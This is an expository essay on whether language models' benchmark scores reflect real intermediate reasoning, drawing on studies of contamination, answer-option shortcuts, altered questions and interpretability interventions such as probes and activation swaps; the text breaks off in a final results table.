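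In *Unveiling the General Intelligence Factor in Language Models*, Ilić (2023) found a single strong dimension of this kind. In *Revealing the Structure of Language Model Capabilities*, Burnell and colleagues (2023) analysed 29 models on 27 tasks and preferred three dimensions, which they interpreted as reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling. The research organisation Epoch AI repeated the analysis with later models in *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025) and found one large general dimension and a smaller second one. Anthropic's Claude models stand out on the second because they are relatively good at tasks that require acting over many steps and relatively weak at vision and mathematics.

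The "Claudiness" dimension separates whole models, which differ in their data, size and training, so it need not be a personality trait of the character called Claude. A developer who puts more effort into programming than into images would produce such a pattern whatever character the model wrote as. The general dimension has even less to do with character, as it mostly tracks how capable a model is. In the analysis by Burnell and colleagues, "reasoning" is the name of a group of tasks on which scores rise and fall together, not of a process inside the models.

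"Personality" would add something only if a model's scores varied in a regular way with the character it writes as. The study by Li and colleagues can check this because it gave each model several characters. On SAT mathematics, the models' scores without a student prompt ranged from 23.0% to 95.3%, while the weak-student prompt changed no model's score by more than 2.3 points. Fitz and colleagues found effects that were larger but differed between models. A highly conscientious character raised Llama-3-70B's score on one part of an ethics test by 6.9 points and slightly lowered Llama 4's.

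## Whether the answers can be reached without the reasoning

The network has to produce the answers by some method, whichever character the model writes as. An exam score is evidence about that method only if a different method would probably have earned a different score.

### How much a pass should change our minds

Suppose we are considering two explanations of a model's answers. Either it uses the intermediate steps that the questions call for, or it uses a shortcut, a regularity in the questions that leads to the right answer without those steps. If the model passes the exam, Bayes' theorem gives the new odds of the first explanation against the second:

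*odds after = odds before × P(pass | steps used) / P(pass | shortcut)*

The likelihood ratio is the probability that a model using the steps would pass, divided by the probability that a model using the shortcut would pass. In an invented example, these probabilities are 90% and 60%, so the ratio is 1.5. Someone who thought it 50% likely that the model used the steps should think it 60% likely after a pass. If the exam were changed so that a model using the shortcut would pass only 10% of the time, the ratio would rise to 9, and a pass would raise that probability from 50% to 90%.

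Failing an exam lowers the probability that a model reasons inside, from 50% to 20% for the first exam and to 10% for the altered one.

The ratio applies to one shortcut at a time. An exam that nobody could pass by remembering answers may still be easy to pass by spotting clues in the options. Passing ten exams that share a weakness is much weaker evidence than multiplying ten ratios would suggest, because a shortcut that works on the first will probably work on the other nine. Altering the questions can also make them harder for a model that does use the steps. If such a model passed the altered exam only 30% of the time, the ratio would be 3 instead of 9.

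### Questions the model may have seen

The simplest way to pass without reasoning is to remember the answers. Exam questions often end up on the internet, where developers collect training text, so a model may have trained on the exam or close copies of it. Researchers call this contamination. A model that has stored every answer will pass whether or not it could have worked them out, which leaves the likelihood ratio at 1 or below.

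A direct test is to give models a new exam of the same kind. Zhang, Da and colleagues did this in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024). They designed GSM1k to match the style and complexity of GSM8k, a widely used set of school mathematics problems, and gave every model the same prompt with five worked examples. Some models' accuracy was up to 13% lower on GSM1k, or up to 8% lower in the later conference version of the paper. Almost every version and size of the Phi and Mistral models did worse on the new problems. The GPT and Claude models of the time showed little difference.

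Zhang and colleagues also measured how likely each model was to generate the original GSM8k problems. Models that were more likely to do so tended to have larger drops, but that likelihood accounted for only about a third of the variation in how the drops ranked (r² = 0.32). Less direct causes may explain the rest. For example, a developer who trains several versions of a model and releases the one with the best GSM8k score will inflate that score even if no version was trained on the exam problems.

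If a model's score shows a drop of this size, say from 80% to 67%, memory of the old exam might account for the 13 points lost but not for the other 67. Zhang and colleagues found that many of the most affected models could still solve new problems. However, a new version of the exam rules out only remembered answers. Since the new problems resemble the old ones, any rule of thumb that works for school word problems in general would work on both.

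Later tests of newer models found a similar mixture. *MathArena* (Balunović, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) tested models on mathematics competitions soon after the organisers released the problems. It found strong signs of contamination in the 2024 AIME, an American competition, but the best models also did well on newer and harder competitions. Memory had inflated some scores but was not their main source.

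### Options without a question

Multiple-choice exams allow another shortcut, which is to guess the question from the options. Suppose the options are Austin, Houston, San Antonio and El Paso. Someone who can't see the question might guess that it asks for the capital of Texas and choose Austin. If the question actually asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, they would be right without knowing that it mentioned Dallas.

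Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (*Artifacts or Abduction*, 2024) gave four models the answer options from three multiple-choice exams without the questions. In 11 of the 12 pairings of model and exam, the model did better than it would have by always choosing the most common answer letter, in one case by 33 percentage points. The researchers found no evidence that memory alone explained this. The models' preferences for individual options didn't fully explain it either, so the models seemed to compare the options with one another. They could sometimes infer a relevant question from the options, and occasionally the original one.

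In a 2025 follow-up on reasoning models, Balepur and colleagues argue that success of this kind isn't always a flaw, because reconstructing a missing question takes some skill. That is a fair defence of the models, but the score still doesn't show that a model went through the intermediate steps, since it may have found a clever way around them.

A model may work through a question when it has one and guess from the options only when it doesn't. So if a model gets 60% from the options alone and 85% with the questions, we can't conclude that the options produced 60 of the 85 points.

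In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested what models do when they have the question. They took multiple-choice questions from a medical exam and replaced the right option with "None of the other answers". A clinician checked which questions still made sense, and 68 did. In the question about when Ben leaves his meeting, this change would remove "one o'clock". A model that had worked out the time should then choose "None of the other answers", while a model that links a familiar question to a familiar answer would no longer have "one o'clock" to choose.

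All six models did worse. Two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, lost 9 and 16 percentage points. The other four lost 26 to 38 points, and Llama 3.3 70B lost the most. The test had so few questions that the 9-point drop amounts to six questions.

A model that relied entirely on recognising the right option would have almost no chance of passing the altered exam. DeepSeek-R1 still got most of the questions right, which is good evidence that it didn't rely on this shortcut for most of them. The larger drops are harder to interpret, because a model could work out the right diagnosis and still choose the nearest alternative. To choose "None of the other answers", it has to reject every other option with some confidence, whereas in the original exam it only had to find the best one. Exam writers may also use this phrase more often as a wrong answer than as the right one, in which case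 training would teach models to avoid it.

### Similar questions with opposite answers

*CausalFlip* (Wang, Zhu and Li, 2026) tests whether a model answers questions by relying on their resemblance to ones it was trained on. The questions come in pairs, and both questions in a pair are about the same three events. In one pair, the first question asks whether an increase in umbrella sales causes traffic jams during the monsoon season, and the second asks whether the monsoon season causes an increase in both. The answers are "no" and "yes", because the rain causes both the umbrella sales and the jams. The researchers trained a small model, Llama-3.2-3B, on one question from each pair and tested it on the other. If the model gave each test question the answer to the most similar training question, it would get nearly all of them wrong.

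A model could also learn that the answer to questions with the first wording is always "no". To prevent this, half of the pairs use events that reverse the answers. For example, typing practice does increase typing speed during city budget week, and city budget week causes neither. The benchmark has three parts, each with 1,000 test questions about a different arrangement of causes. In the umbrella example, one event causes the other two. In the chain questions, one event causes a second, which causes a third. In the collider questions, two events separately cause a third.

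| Training | Common cause | Chain | Collider |
|---|---|---|---|
| None on these questions | 52.9% | 61.2% | 62.9% |
| Answers only | 52.4% | 63.9% | 65.5% |
| Answers with written steps | 89.2% | 69.0% | 85.6% |
| Steps gradually removed from the training target | 90.0% | 75.7% | 84.9% |

The model trained on answers alone seems to have learned very little from them, right or wrong, since its accuracy hardly differed from that of the untrained model. Wang and colleagues take its poor results as a sign that it relies on matching meanings. But a model that did only this would score close to 0%, and this one scored at or above the 50% expected from guessing.

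A shortcut could also explain the higher scores. In the typing example, city budget week is unrelated to the other two events, and all the reversed pairs in the common-cause part are built this way. A model could answer correctly without any idea of what causes what by checking whether one event looks out of place and combining the result with the wording of the question. Training on written steps that identify the causal arrangement may have helped the model learn to spot the odd event.

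In a second test, Wang and colleagues put the same irrelevant sentences before the written steps in every training example. Accuracy fell by an average of 16.1 percentage points for the model trained on full steps, and by 9.2 points for the model whose steps had been gradually removed. They conclude that the second model depends less on surface meaning. A simpler possible explanation is that it had less training in producing the irrelevant sentences, because those sentences come first and the method removes the earliest tokens from the training target first.

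### New numbers and small kiwis

In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues at Apple (2024) turned 100 GSM8k problems into templates and generated 50 versions of each with different names and numbers. They did not train the models on these versions. Most of the models they tested scored lower on average on these versions than on the originals, and their scores varied from one set of versions to another. GPT-4o's average hardly changed.

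The drops were much larger when the researchers added a sentence that seems relevant but doesn't affect the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice as many on Sunday as on Friday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The total is 190. Some models subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. With such sentences added, accuracy fell by 17.5 percentage points for o1-preview and by about 65 for the model with the largest drop.

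A model that subtracts the small kiwis has probably learned that every number in a school problem gets used, which is usually true. The result is evidence of a shortcut, but one within a longer calculation. To reach 185, a model has to double Friday's 44 to get 88 for Sunday and add up the three days before subtracting, and it seems to have got those intermediate steps right. The models in this study are two years old, so the results don't describe current ones.

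### Concepts that a model can define but not use

An exam for people usually asks only a few questions about each concept. Mancoridis, Weeks and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, explain why this is enough for people and may not be for models. Let *c* be the correct way to apply a concept, and let *H* be the set of ways in which people understand or misunderstand it. A small set of questions *S* is a good exam for people if

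*f ∈ H and f(x) = c(x) for every x in S ⇒ f = c*

Anyone who answers these questions correctly must understand the concept, because every human misunderstanding would cause at least one mistake. For example, if the only common misunderstanding about state capitals is that they are always the largest cities, asking for the capital of Texas will expose it. But the argument fails for a model whose misunderstanding is outside *H*, the set of human misunderstandings. Such a model could name the capital of Texas correctly and then make a mistake that no person would make.

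Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding, after the façades that supposedly hid the poverty of Russian villages from Catherine the Great. In their main example, GPT-4o correctly explains that in an ABAB rhyme scheme the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. When asked to complete a poem in this scheme, it supplies a word that doesn't rhyme. When asked whether the word rhymes, it correctly answers that it doesn't.

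"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. When a model had defined a concept correctly, the researchers asked it to judge whether something was an example of the concept, to write an example and to edit one. The "potemkin rate", which measures failure on these tasks, was 0.55 for judging examples and 0.40 for each of the other two. The first figure is scaled so that 1 corresponds to guessing between two answers, so 0.55 means that about 27% of the judgements were wrong.

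This is strong evidence that we can infer less from a model's correct definition than from a person's. It is weaker evidence that the models had no grasp of the concepts, since their judgements were still well above chance. The rhyme example may also involve a separate difficulty, because language models process words as tokens and have little direct information about how words sound.

Construct validity is how well a test measures the ability it is meant to measure. A bathroom scale gives precise readings but is a poor test of fitness. For *Measuring What Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 language model benchmarks from leading conferences. Only 16% of the benchmarks came with statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty for comparing models. The paper also uses AIME to show how an exam for people can mislead when researchers reuse it to test models.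 Candidates sit AIME without a calculator, so its problems use numbers that are easy to work with. A model's score on them is weak evidence of how it would do with larger numbers, which are harder for language models.

A low likelihood ratio is one form of poor construct validity. The exam may work well for people, because few of them could have memorised thousands of old questions or would think to compare the options the way a model does. The same exam is then a worse test of a model.

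### Sixteen right answers in a row

Humanity's First Exam, which Google DeepMind released in November 2026, tests models on both varied and repeated questions. Kelly and colleagues started with failures that people had shared on social media, then wrote new questions that each target one simple skill. According to Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, each of the 136 question families has an original question and three variants with different wording, objects or layout but the same logic. A model gets credit for a family only if it answers each of the four questions correctly on all four attempts.

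Independent slips don't explain why the five best models averaged 85.8% on whole families, after 96% to 98% on single attempts. A family requires sixteen right answers. If a model is right 97% of the time and its mistakes are independent, its chance of completing a family is 0.97¹⁶, or 61%, well below the 85.8% the models averaged.

The models' mistakes must therefore be concentrated in certain families. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, the best of the 18 models, got 97.8% right on single attempts and completed 92.4% of the families. We would expect these scores if, for example, it made no mistakes in about 126 families and was right about 71% of the time in the other ten. The real pattern is surely less tidy, but the risk of error can't be the same for every question.

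The gap doesn't show that the models are unreliable at everything or that they lack the skills they fail at. All five leading models scored 100% on a looser measure, which Faisal describes as solving a family at least once.

The family score combines different kinds of failure, but the individual answers could show why a model fails some families. If a model answers one variant correctly on every attempt and another wrongly on every attempt, the wording or layout is causing the errors. If it answers the same question correctly on some attempts and wrongly on others, an unreliable step is more likely, because the question hasn't changed.

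Misread pictures are a further complication. Rojas (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* that 79 of the families include images and 57 contain only text. Misjudged positions, directions or paths accounted for 31% of the wrong answers, and miscounted objects for 23%. Kelly and colleagues also found that extra reasoning improved answers much less on visual questions than on text questions.

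The choice of questions also affects the scores. Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five models got it wrong in four attempts. They did this in May and June 2026 with older models such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Google's *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* reports significant progress over the six months before the launch. Because the exam consists of questions that some model was known to get wrong, 85.8% doesn't estimate how reliable these models are on easy questions in general. Contamination probably didn't raise the scores much, since Google DeepMind keeps 432 of the 544 questions private.

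### People fail altered questions too

Defenders of the models often object that people also fail altered questions, so a drop in a model's score proves little. Even on Humanity's First Exam, which the researchers designed to be easy for people, human raters averaged 90.8% on a single attempt, Faisal reports. The best models scored higher. People also might not match the models at answering every question in a family correctly. If their errors were independent, raters with this accuracy would get sixteen answers right in a row only 21% of the time.

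The objection concerns P(pass | steps used) in the likelihood ratio. Researchers who treat a drop in accuracy as a sign of a shortcut usually assume that a model using the steps would do as well on the altered questions as on the originals. If people also do much worse on the altered questions, as a tired pupil might by subtracting the small kiwis, this assumption is doubtful and the model's drop is weaker evidence. This is a serious objection to the medical study, *GSM-Symbolic* and *CausalFlip*, none of which tested people on the altered questions.

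It has much less force where researchers did test people. People answered far more of the riddles correctly when the trick was removed, while models answered far fewer correctly. Removing the trick had made the riddles easier for anyone who read them carefully, so the models' lower accuracy is good evidence that many of their answers to the originals depended on familiar wording.

People are an imperfect standard, though, because they use shortcuts too. Researchers could instead estimate the effect of an alteration by giving the model the intermediate steps. In the medical study, they could state the correct diagnosis or treatment in the prompt and see whether the model then chooses "None of the other answers". If it still picks a wrong option, the format is at least part of the problem. If it gets nearly all the altered questions right, the format didn't cause the original drop, and that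 drop is much stronger evidence that the model hadn't worked out the answers itself.

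## Whether the intermediate steps are inside the model and are used

Stating the diagnosis in the prompt tests whether a model can use an intermediate step that someone else supplies. To find out whether the model produces the step itself, researchers can record its activations while it processes a question. If they can read the step from the activations, the information is there. To learn whether the answer depends on that information, they have to change the activations that carry it and let the computation continue.

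### Reading the state from the activations

Researchers could read the state with a probe, the kind of classifier that Karvonen used on his chess network. Suppose we give a model questions about 1,000 American cities, record its activations at the end of each question, and train the probe to name the state. The simplest kind of probe computes a score for each state *s*,

*score(s) = **w**ₛ · **h** + bₛ*

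where **h** is the list of activations, and **w**ₛ and *b*ₛ are numbers that training adjusts. The probe names the state with the highest score. If it also names the right state for cities outside the 1,000, the activations carry information about the state in a form that simple arithmetic can extract.

The model may not use that information, since it could represent Texas and still get "Austin" from a stored link. A complicated probe may also identify the city from the activations and look up the state in its own parameters. A simple probe is less likely to do this, but it can still read a variable that has no effect on the answer.

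A representation that researchers can read from a model's activations can control one answer and have no visible effect on another. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, published by Anthropic researchers in July 2026, describes a clear example. The researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish and could read the word "Spanish" from its activations in every task they set. They then replaced the internal representation of "Spanish" with that of "French". When asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the model switched from Gabriel García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But it still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage, so it must have relied on some other trace of the language for that task. Results were similar across eight passages.

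### Copying Texas into another question

To test whether the answer depends on a variable, researchers often copy activations from one question into another, which they call an interchange intervention. Take the hypothesis that a model first finds the state from the city and then finds the capital from the state. The test goes as follows:

1. Run the model on "What is the capital of the state that contains Dallas?" and save the activations that supposedly hold "Texas".
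2. Run it on the same question about Oakland, to which it should answer "Sacramento".
3. Run the Oakland question again, but overwrite the corresponding activations with the saved ones and let the later layers finish the computation.
4. Make the same change to the hypothesis on paper. The question is still about Oakland, but the state is now Texas, so the predicted answer is "Austin".
5. Check whether the model answered "Austin".

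A match is good evidence, but the saved activations might already have held "Austin" instead of "Texas". We can test which they held by changing the second question to, for example, "What is the largest city in the state that contains Oakland?" The model should output "Houston" if the saved activations hold the state, and "Austin" if they hold the answer to the first question.

Researchers repeat the test on many pairs of questions and report the interchange intervention accuracy:

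*accuracy = pairs where the model's answer matches the hypothesis / all pairs tested*

If the model gives the predicted answer for 80 of 100 pairs, the accuracy is 80%. This figure depends partly on which pairs are chosen, because when both cities are in the same state, the hypothesis predicts no change, and its prediction is correct even if the copied activations do nothing. If a quarter of the pairs are like this, activations that have no effect will score 25%.

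Causal abstraction extends the test to every variable in a hypothesis, whereas a single successful swap only shows that the answer depends on one variable. Here the variables would include the state and what the question asks for, such as a capital. Copying either one should leave the other unchanged. If the model's answers match the hypothesis's predictions when the variables are copied separately and in combination, the hypothesis is a simplified description of the network, in which the variables affect one another as the corresponding groups of activations do.

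### A map that fits any algorithm

Researchers have to decide which activations hold "Texas". The information is usually spread over many of them, so researchers look for a map that converts the activations into the variables of their hypothesis. They then change a variable, apply the map in reverse and put the resulting activations back into the network. Sutter and colleagues showed in 2025 that with unrestricted nonlinear maps, almost any algorithm can be fitted to a network, so a good fit alone doesn't show that the network uses that algorithm.

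For example, this can happen in a network that only looks up answers. Suppose it has a separate pattern of activations for each city, and each pattern leads directly to a capital. We could design a map that turns every pattern into two labels, the city's state and its place in an alphabetical list of that state's cities. To test the hypothesis, we take Oakland's pattern, change the state label to Texas and reverse the map. This produces the pattern of some city in Texas, and the network answers "Austin". The interchange accuracy would be 100% because the map contains the information about which state each city is in, even though the network never works out a state.

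Researchers usually guard against this by allowing only simple maps, such as linear ones, or by fixing the map before the test and trying it on new questions. Neither method is perfect. The work on line breaks in Claude showed that a model may store a quantity as a position on a curve, which a linear map can miss. The results of an intervention are therefore more convincing when the researchers did not need to fit a map to the answers they hoped to see.

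### How Claude 3.5 Haiku gets to Austin

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes the sentence "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". A single neuron in such a model often responds to several unrelated things, so the researchers trained a more readable network to imitate part of the original. Only a few of its 30 million features are active at once, and many of the features respond to one recognisable concept. The researchers worked out which features raised the activity of which others, leading to the answer "Austin", and grouped features with related meanings by hand.

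Features for Dallas activated features for Texas. Features for the word "capital" activated others that pushed the model towards naming a capital city. Together with the Texas features, these led the model to answer "Austin". The researchers also found a path from Dallas to Austin that bypasses Texas.

Because the readable network only approximates the original, the researchers tested these findings in Claude 3.5 Haiku itself. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but hardly affected those for naming a capital, and the model gave the capitals of other states. Suppressing the features for naming a capital made the model answer with something other than a capital. For the main test, the researchers took the California features from the same sentence with Oakland in place of Dallas. When they activated these features in the Dallas sentence and suppressed the Texas features,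 the model answered "Sacramento".

A stored link between Dallas and Austin can't explain "Sacramento", since the sentence still mentioned Dallas. The researchers identified and labelled the features before measuring the effects of changing them, so they did not choose the features or labels to produce the result. However, they pushed the suppressed features below zero, which doesn't happen in normal operation, so the experiment shows only that the path through Texas can determine the answer. Without interference, the model may get "Austin" from both this path and the direct one, and the experiment doesn't measure how much each contributes.

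Lindsey and colleagues report that their method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even then it captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. They present the published cases as successes, not as a representative sample. The one-quarter figure measures how often the method was useful, not how often the model used intermediate steps. For the other prompts, the steps might have been absent, or present in a form the method misses.

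### A diagnosis that nobody mentioned

The same paper has an example closer to an exam question. The prompt describes a woman who is 30 weeks pregnant and has high blood pressure, severe pain in the upper right of her abdomen, a mild headache, nausea and slightly raised liver enzymes. It asks which one other symptom to check for. Claude 3.5 Haiku's two most likely answers were visual disturbances and protein in the urine. Both are signs of preeclampsia, a dangerous pregnancy complication that the prompt doesn't name.

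Features for preeclampsia were active before the model named a symptom. Their strongest input came from features for pregnancy, followed by those for blood pressure. Features for disorders of the gallbladder and bile ducts, another possible cause, were also active. When the researchers suppressed the preeclampsia features, the model's most likely suggestion became decreased appetite, a common symptom of those disorders.

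The change is informative because the model moved to a symptom of the rival diagnosis, whereas a damaged model could have suggested anything. But this is a single case with textbook symptoms, and another case in the paper is less clear. For a man with breathlessness and swollen ankles, the model suggested asking about chest pain, which would help a doctor distinguish heart failure from a blocked artery. But the symptoms in the prompt gave only weak input to the features for a blocked artery, and the researchers couldn't tell whether the model was weighing the two possibilities. They say it seems to use many rules of thumb in parallel, some medically sounder than others.

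### Combining facts from separate documents

The answers to questions about real places may have been in a model's training data. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2025), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, avoided this problem by inventing facts. They trained four models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3 8B, on 693 pairs of linked facts, such as that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in a city called Showing. For 450 of the pairs, the training data also included the two-step question "In which city was Russ's spouse born?" with its answer, so that the models could learn the task. For the other 243, the training data included only the separate facts.

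The models recalled the separate facts almost perfectly. They did well on the new two-step questions when they could write out the steps, but did no better than chance when they had to answer immediately.

One possible reason is that the model stores the two facts in the wrong order. It has to find Hay before it can look up where Hay was born, so if it stores the birthplace in an earlier layer than the marriage, it finds Hay too late. Balesni and colleagues therefore trained Llama 3 8B to store the marriages in its earlier layers and the birthplaces in later ones, but the model still failed. In another attempt, they trained one of its middle layers to represent the spouse. This worked for the couples in the training questions but didn't carry over to others.

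The result changed when only the first fact was invented. The researchers taught Llama 3 8B invented facts about fictional people, such as that Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favourite programming language is Scala. They then asked questions that also required a real fact, such as the year her favourite language was released. Across 17 sets of invented facts, the model answered about 20% of these two-step questions correctly without writing out its working. It knew over 99% of the invented facts and about 65% of the real ones, so it would have scored about 65% if it had always combined the facts it knew.

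No document in the original training data could have linked Nadia to Scala's release year. To give the right year more often than chance, the model had to use the fact that her favourite language is Scala. This is very good evidence of an unwritten intermediate step, and it doesn't depend on interpreting the activations. It is also evidence of how unreliable such steps can be, at least in a model with 8 billion parameters.

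Llama 3 8B could also answer questions combining two invented facts if both appeared in the same training document or in the prompt. Success after training on both facts together is harder to interpret. Balesni and colleagues point out that such a document directly links Russ to Showing, so the model could learn that association and ignore Hay. Many exam questions combine facts that textbooks also discuss together, so a model could answer them correctly in the same way.

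### Answering by choice of language

Hagendorff and Fabi (2025), in *Beyond Chains of Thought*, tested unwritten reasoning on a larger scale. One of their 4,000 items tells the model to answer an unrelated question in another language, say Italian, if 4 + 7 is greater than 2 + 5, and in English if 2 + 5 is greater. The model has to make the comparison before it writes anything, because its first word shows which language it is using. Other items involve cause and effect, people's beliefs, or where things are in a room.

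The correct choice was always the language other than English. GPT-4.5, the best of 18 models, got about 75% of the items right, while Llama 4 Scout got 11.5%. A model could score well by switching language whenever the prompt mentioned another one, so Hagendorff and Fabi also ran 800 items in which English was correct, and the models averaged 86.5% on these.

The reversed test rules out this shortcut as a general explanation. If a model ignored the condition and chose the other language 75% of the time, it would score 75% on the main test and 25% on the reversed one. Whatever its preference, its two scores would add up to 100%. As a group, the models scored well above that total, so their choice of language must have depended on the condition.

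It is less clear that the models went through several steps. On the question of whether sound travels faster in a solid or a gas, for example, a model could choose the right language just by recognising the familiar statement. Hagendorff and Fabi acknowledge that they can't tell when models rely on such rules of thumb. They also left out reasoning models, whose hidden working could have contained the steps.

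### Looking back for Carla's drink

Researchers can show that a model uses an intermediate variable without knowing what the variable is. In *LLMs use Lookbacks to solve simple Theory of Mind tasks*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues used interchange interventions to distinguish two possibilities for what such a variable is. In one of their stories, Bob fills a bottle with beer, then Carla fills a cup with coffee. The question is what Carla believes the cup contains, and the correct answer is coffee.

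They hypothesize that the model labels people, containers and drinks by order. When it reaches the question, it works out that Carla and the cup go with the second drink. It keeps "second" as a pointer and uses it to look back in the story and retrieve the drink itself.

To test this, the researchers used another story, in which Carla goes first and fills the cup with tea. If they copy the pointer from this story into the one about beer and coffee, the model should fetch the first drink there and answer "beer". If they copy the drink itself, the model should answer "tea". The "beer" prediction is especially useful because beer isn't the right answer to either question, so copying an answer from one story to the other couldn't produce it.

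The researchers applied the same method to what the characters can see. When Karen can't see Max fill a jar with coffee, the right answer is that what she believes is in the jar is unknown. If the researchers copy in the representation of visibility from a story where one character can see the other, the answer should change to "coffee".

Prakash and colleagues conclude that language models "appear to use a coherent algorithmic process" for these questions instead of relying on memorisation. The stories all follow a narrow pattern, so the algorithm may only track who handled what and who could see it. Still, the method identifies the intermediate variables within that pattern in much more detail than an exam score could.

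### When "attack" means "pick up"

A reasoning model's internal representations can change over thousands of tokens. *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* (Kharlapenko, Stolfo and colleagues, 2026) studied this in QwQ-32B, an openly available reasoning model, using puzzles about moving four blocks from one arrangement to another. The model solved 96% of the puzzles when the actions were described in ordinary words, and about a third when those words were replaced with unrelated ones, such as "attack" for "pick up". Its accuracy varied from 5% to 47% across 15 sets of replacement words.

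The researchers recorded the model's activations at the words for each action at several points in its working. Over roughly the first 7,000 tokens, the representations of "attack" and the words used for "pick up" in other versions of the puzzle became more alike. The model seemed to be replacing each word's usual meaning with its role there.

To check whether this helped, the researchers took representations from successful solutions and added them to the model's activations early in its work on new puzzles. Accuracy rose, in some versions by up to 10 percentage points. Representations averaged over all the versions worked better than those from the same version, as expected if the useful part is the action's role rather than the word for it. From about layer 20 onwards, both kinds of representation worked better than random vectors. In earlier layers even random vectors helped, perhaps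 because they weakened the words' misleading ordinary meanings.

The effects in other tests were smaller. Subtracting the adapted representations lowered accuracy by only 2.9 percentage points more than subtracting shuffled ones. The model also kept reasonable accuracy when the researchers gave every action the same representation for part of the working, so it must have had other ways to keep track of the actions. The adapted representations seem to contribute to the solutions without being essential to them.

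Similar changes occurred when the researchers gave QwQ-32B's working to the model it was built from, so the adaptation isn't special to reasoning models. They conclude that language models in general adapt their representations to the context, and that reasoning models write enough text to benefit from this. They studied only one reasoning model and one kind of puzzle.

### Swapping a spider for an ant

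The largest set of interventions on unwritten steps comes from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. The researchers wanted to find concepts that a model is ready to put into words but may never write. For each layer, they measured how a small change in the activations affects the final layer, both at the current token and at later ones, and averaged the result over 1,000 texts. If **J** is this average effect, they read a list of activations **h** as

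*lens(**h**) = softmax(**W** · norm(**Jh**))*

Here **W** is the table the model uses to convert final activations into scores for each token, norm is a rescaling step, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The result is a ranked list of words that the activations tend on average to make the model say. The title of Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) refers to a neuroscientific theory about which brain activity is available for deliberate use. The paper introduces its work by comparing it to this theory, but the experiments don't depend on the comparison.

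When a model reads "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens shows "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the sentence nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the spider and ant components of the activations and left the rest unchanged, the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. They repeated this on 50 two-step questions, each time with a randomly chosen replacement of the same kind. The answer changed to the one implied by the replacement in 54% of trials for Claude Haiku 4.5 and in 70% for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Merely disrupting the model would rarely produce these answers.

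The spider component could contain a little of the answer, 8, in which case the swap would work without any intermediate step. The researchers checked this by swapping the answers directly and comparing the layers at which the two swaps took effect. Swapping the animals took effect about 17 percent earlier, so the model seems to use the animal before it has the number of legs. Intermediate results also appeared before the answer in a longer calculation, (4 + 17) × 2 + 7. Over successive layers, the lens ranked 21 highest, then 42, and finally the answer, 49.

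The researchers also built a probe for the unwritten step in each of 90 two-step questions, then split each probe into the part that the lens can express in words and the remainder. The first part accounted for only 10–15% of the probe's variance, but swapping it produced the predicted answer in 61% of trials. Swapping the remainder did so in 28%, and in only 6% when the researchers also held the first part fixed. Most of what the probe detected therefore had little influence on the answer.

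The model may still have used an intermediate step when a swap fails. The lens covers only concepts that the model can express as a single token, and swaps failed more often when the concept was only weakly visible beforehand. In a broader test of 16 kinds of question, such as a country's capital, language or continent, the same swap gave the predicted answer in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when the researchers doubled its strength. Swaps worked best for countries and worst for numbers.

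In another experiment, the researchers removed the ten strongest of these word-like components at each token, except those for words the model was about to output. When they did this across enough layers, Sonnet 4.5's accuracy on the two-step questions fell almost to zero, but its score on the multiple-choice exam MMLU hardly changed. The model also did much better on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, when it could write out its working than when it had to answer directly.

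This is a rare direct connection between an internal mechanism and an exam score. Sonnet 4.5 can evidently get nearly all its MMLU points without representations that it needs for simple two-step questions. The researchers group MMLU with tasks that a model can do by shallow classification, comparison or recall. Some MMLU questions may still involve intermediate variables that the lens doesn't detect, but the score alone is poor evidence that the model used the kind the lens does detect.

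Anthropic's researchers ran these experiments on the company's own models, which outsiders can't examine in the same way. The lens also works on openly available models, and *J-Space*, a commentary on Hugging Face, tries to reproduce a small example on one of them.

### Patterns that also appear in controls

*Ordinary LLMs Implicitly Take Reasoning Steps*, a summary of the Dallas and medical traces, ends with the question of whether much older kinds of neural network would also seem to reason if researchers interpreted them the same way. Running the same analysis on a network that shouldn't have the mechanism would test this.

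Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026), in *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, did this for latent reasoning models. These models feed an internal state, called a latent thought, back in as their next input instead of writing out their intermediate steps. Earlier researchers had seen two patterns in these thoughts. On problems that require finding a path through a network of linked statements, a model called Coconut seemed to consider several paths and gradually settle on the right one. On arithmetic problems, researchers could read intermediate results from the thoughts of a model called CODI, as if it were using a scratchpad.

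Aswal and colleagues trained small versions of Coconut and CODI and compared them with controls. One control was trained like Coconut, but with fixed pause tokens instead of thoughts it could feed back. It showed the same search-like pattern as Coconut, and intermediate results could be read from it even more often than from CODI. These patterns therefore can't be evidence that feeding thoughts back produces a search or a scratchpad.

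The researchers also removed the thoughts, with these effects on accuracy:

| Model | Path problems | Without thoughts | Arithmetic | Without thoughts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 98.0% | 97.8% | 35.7% | 7.7% |
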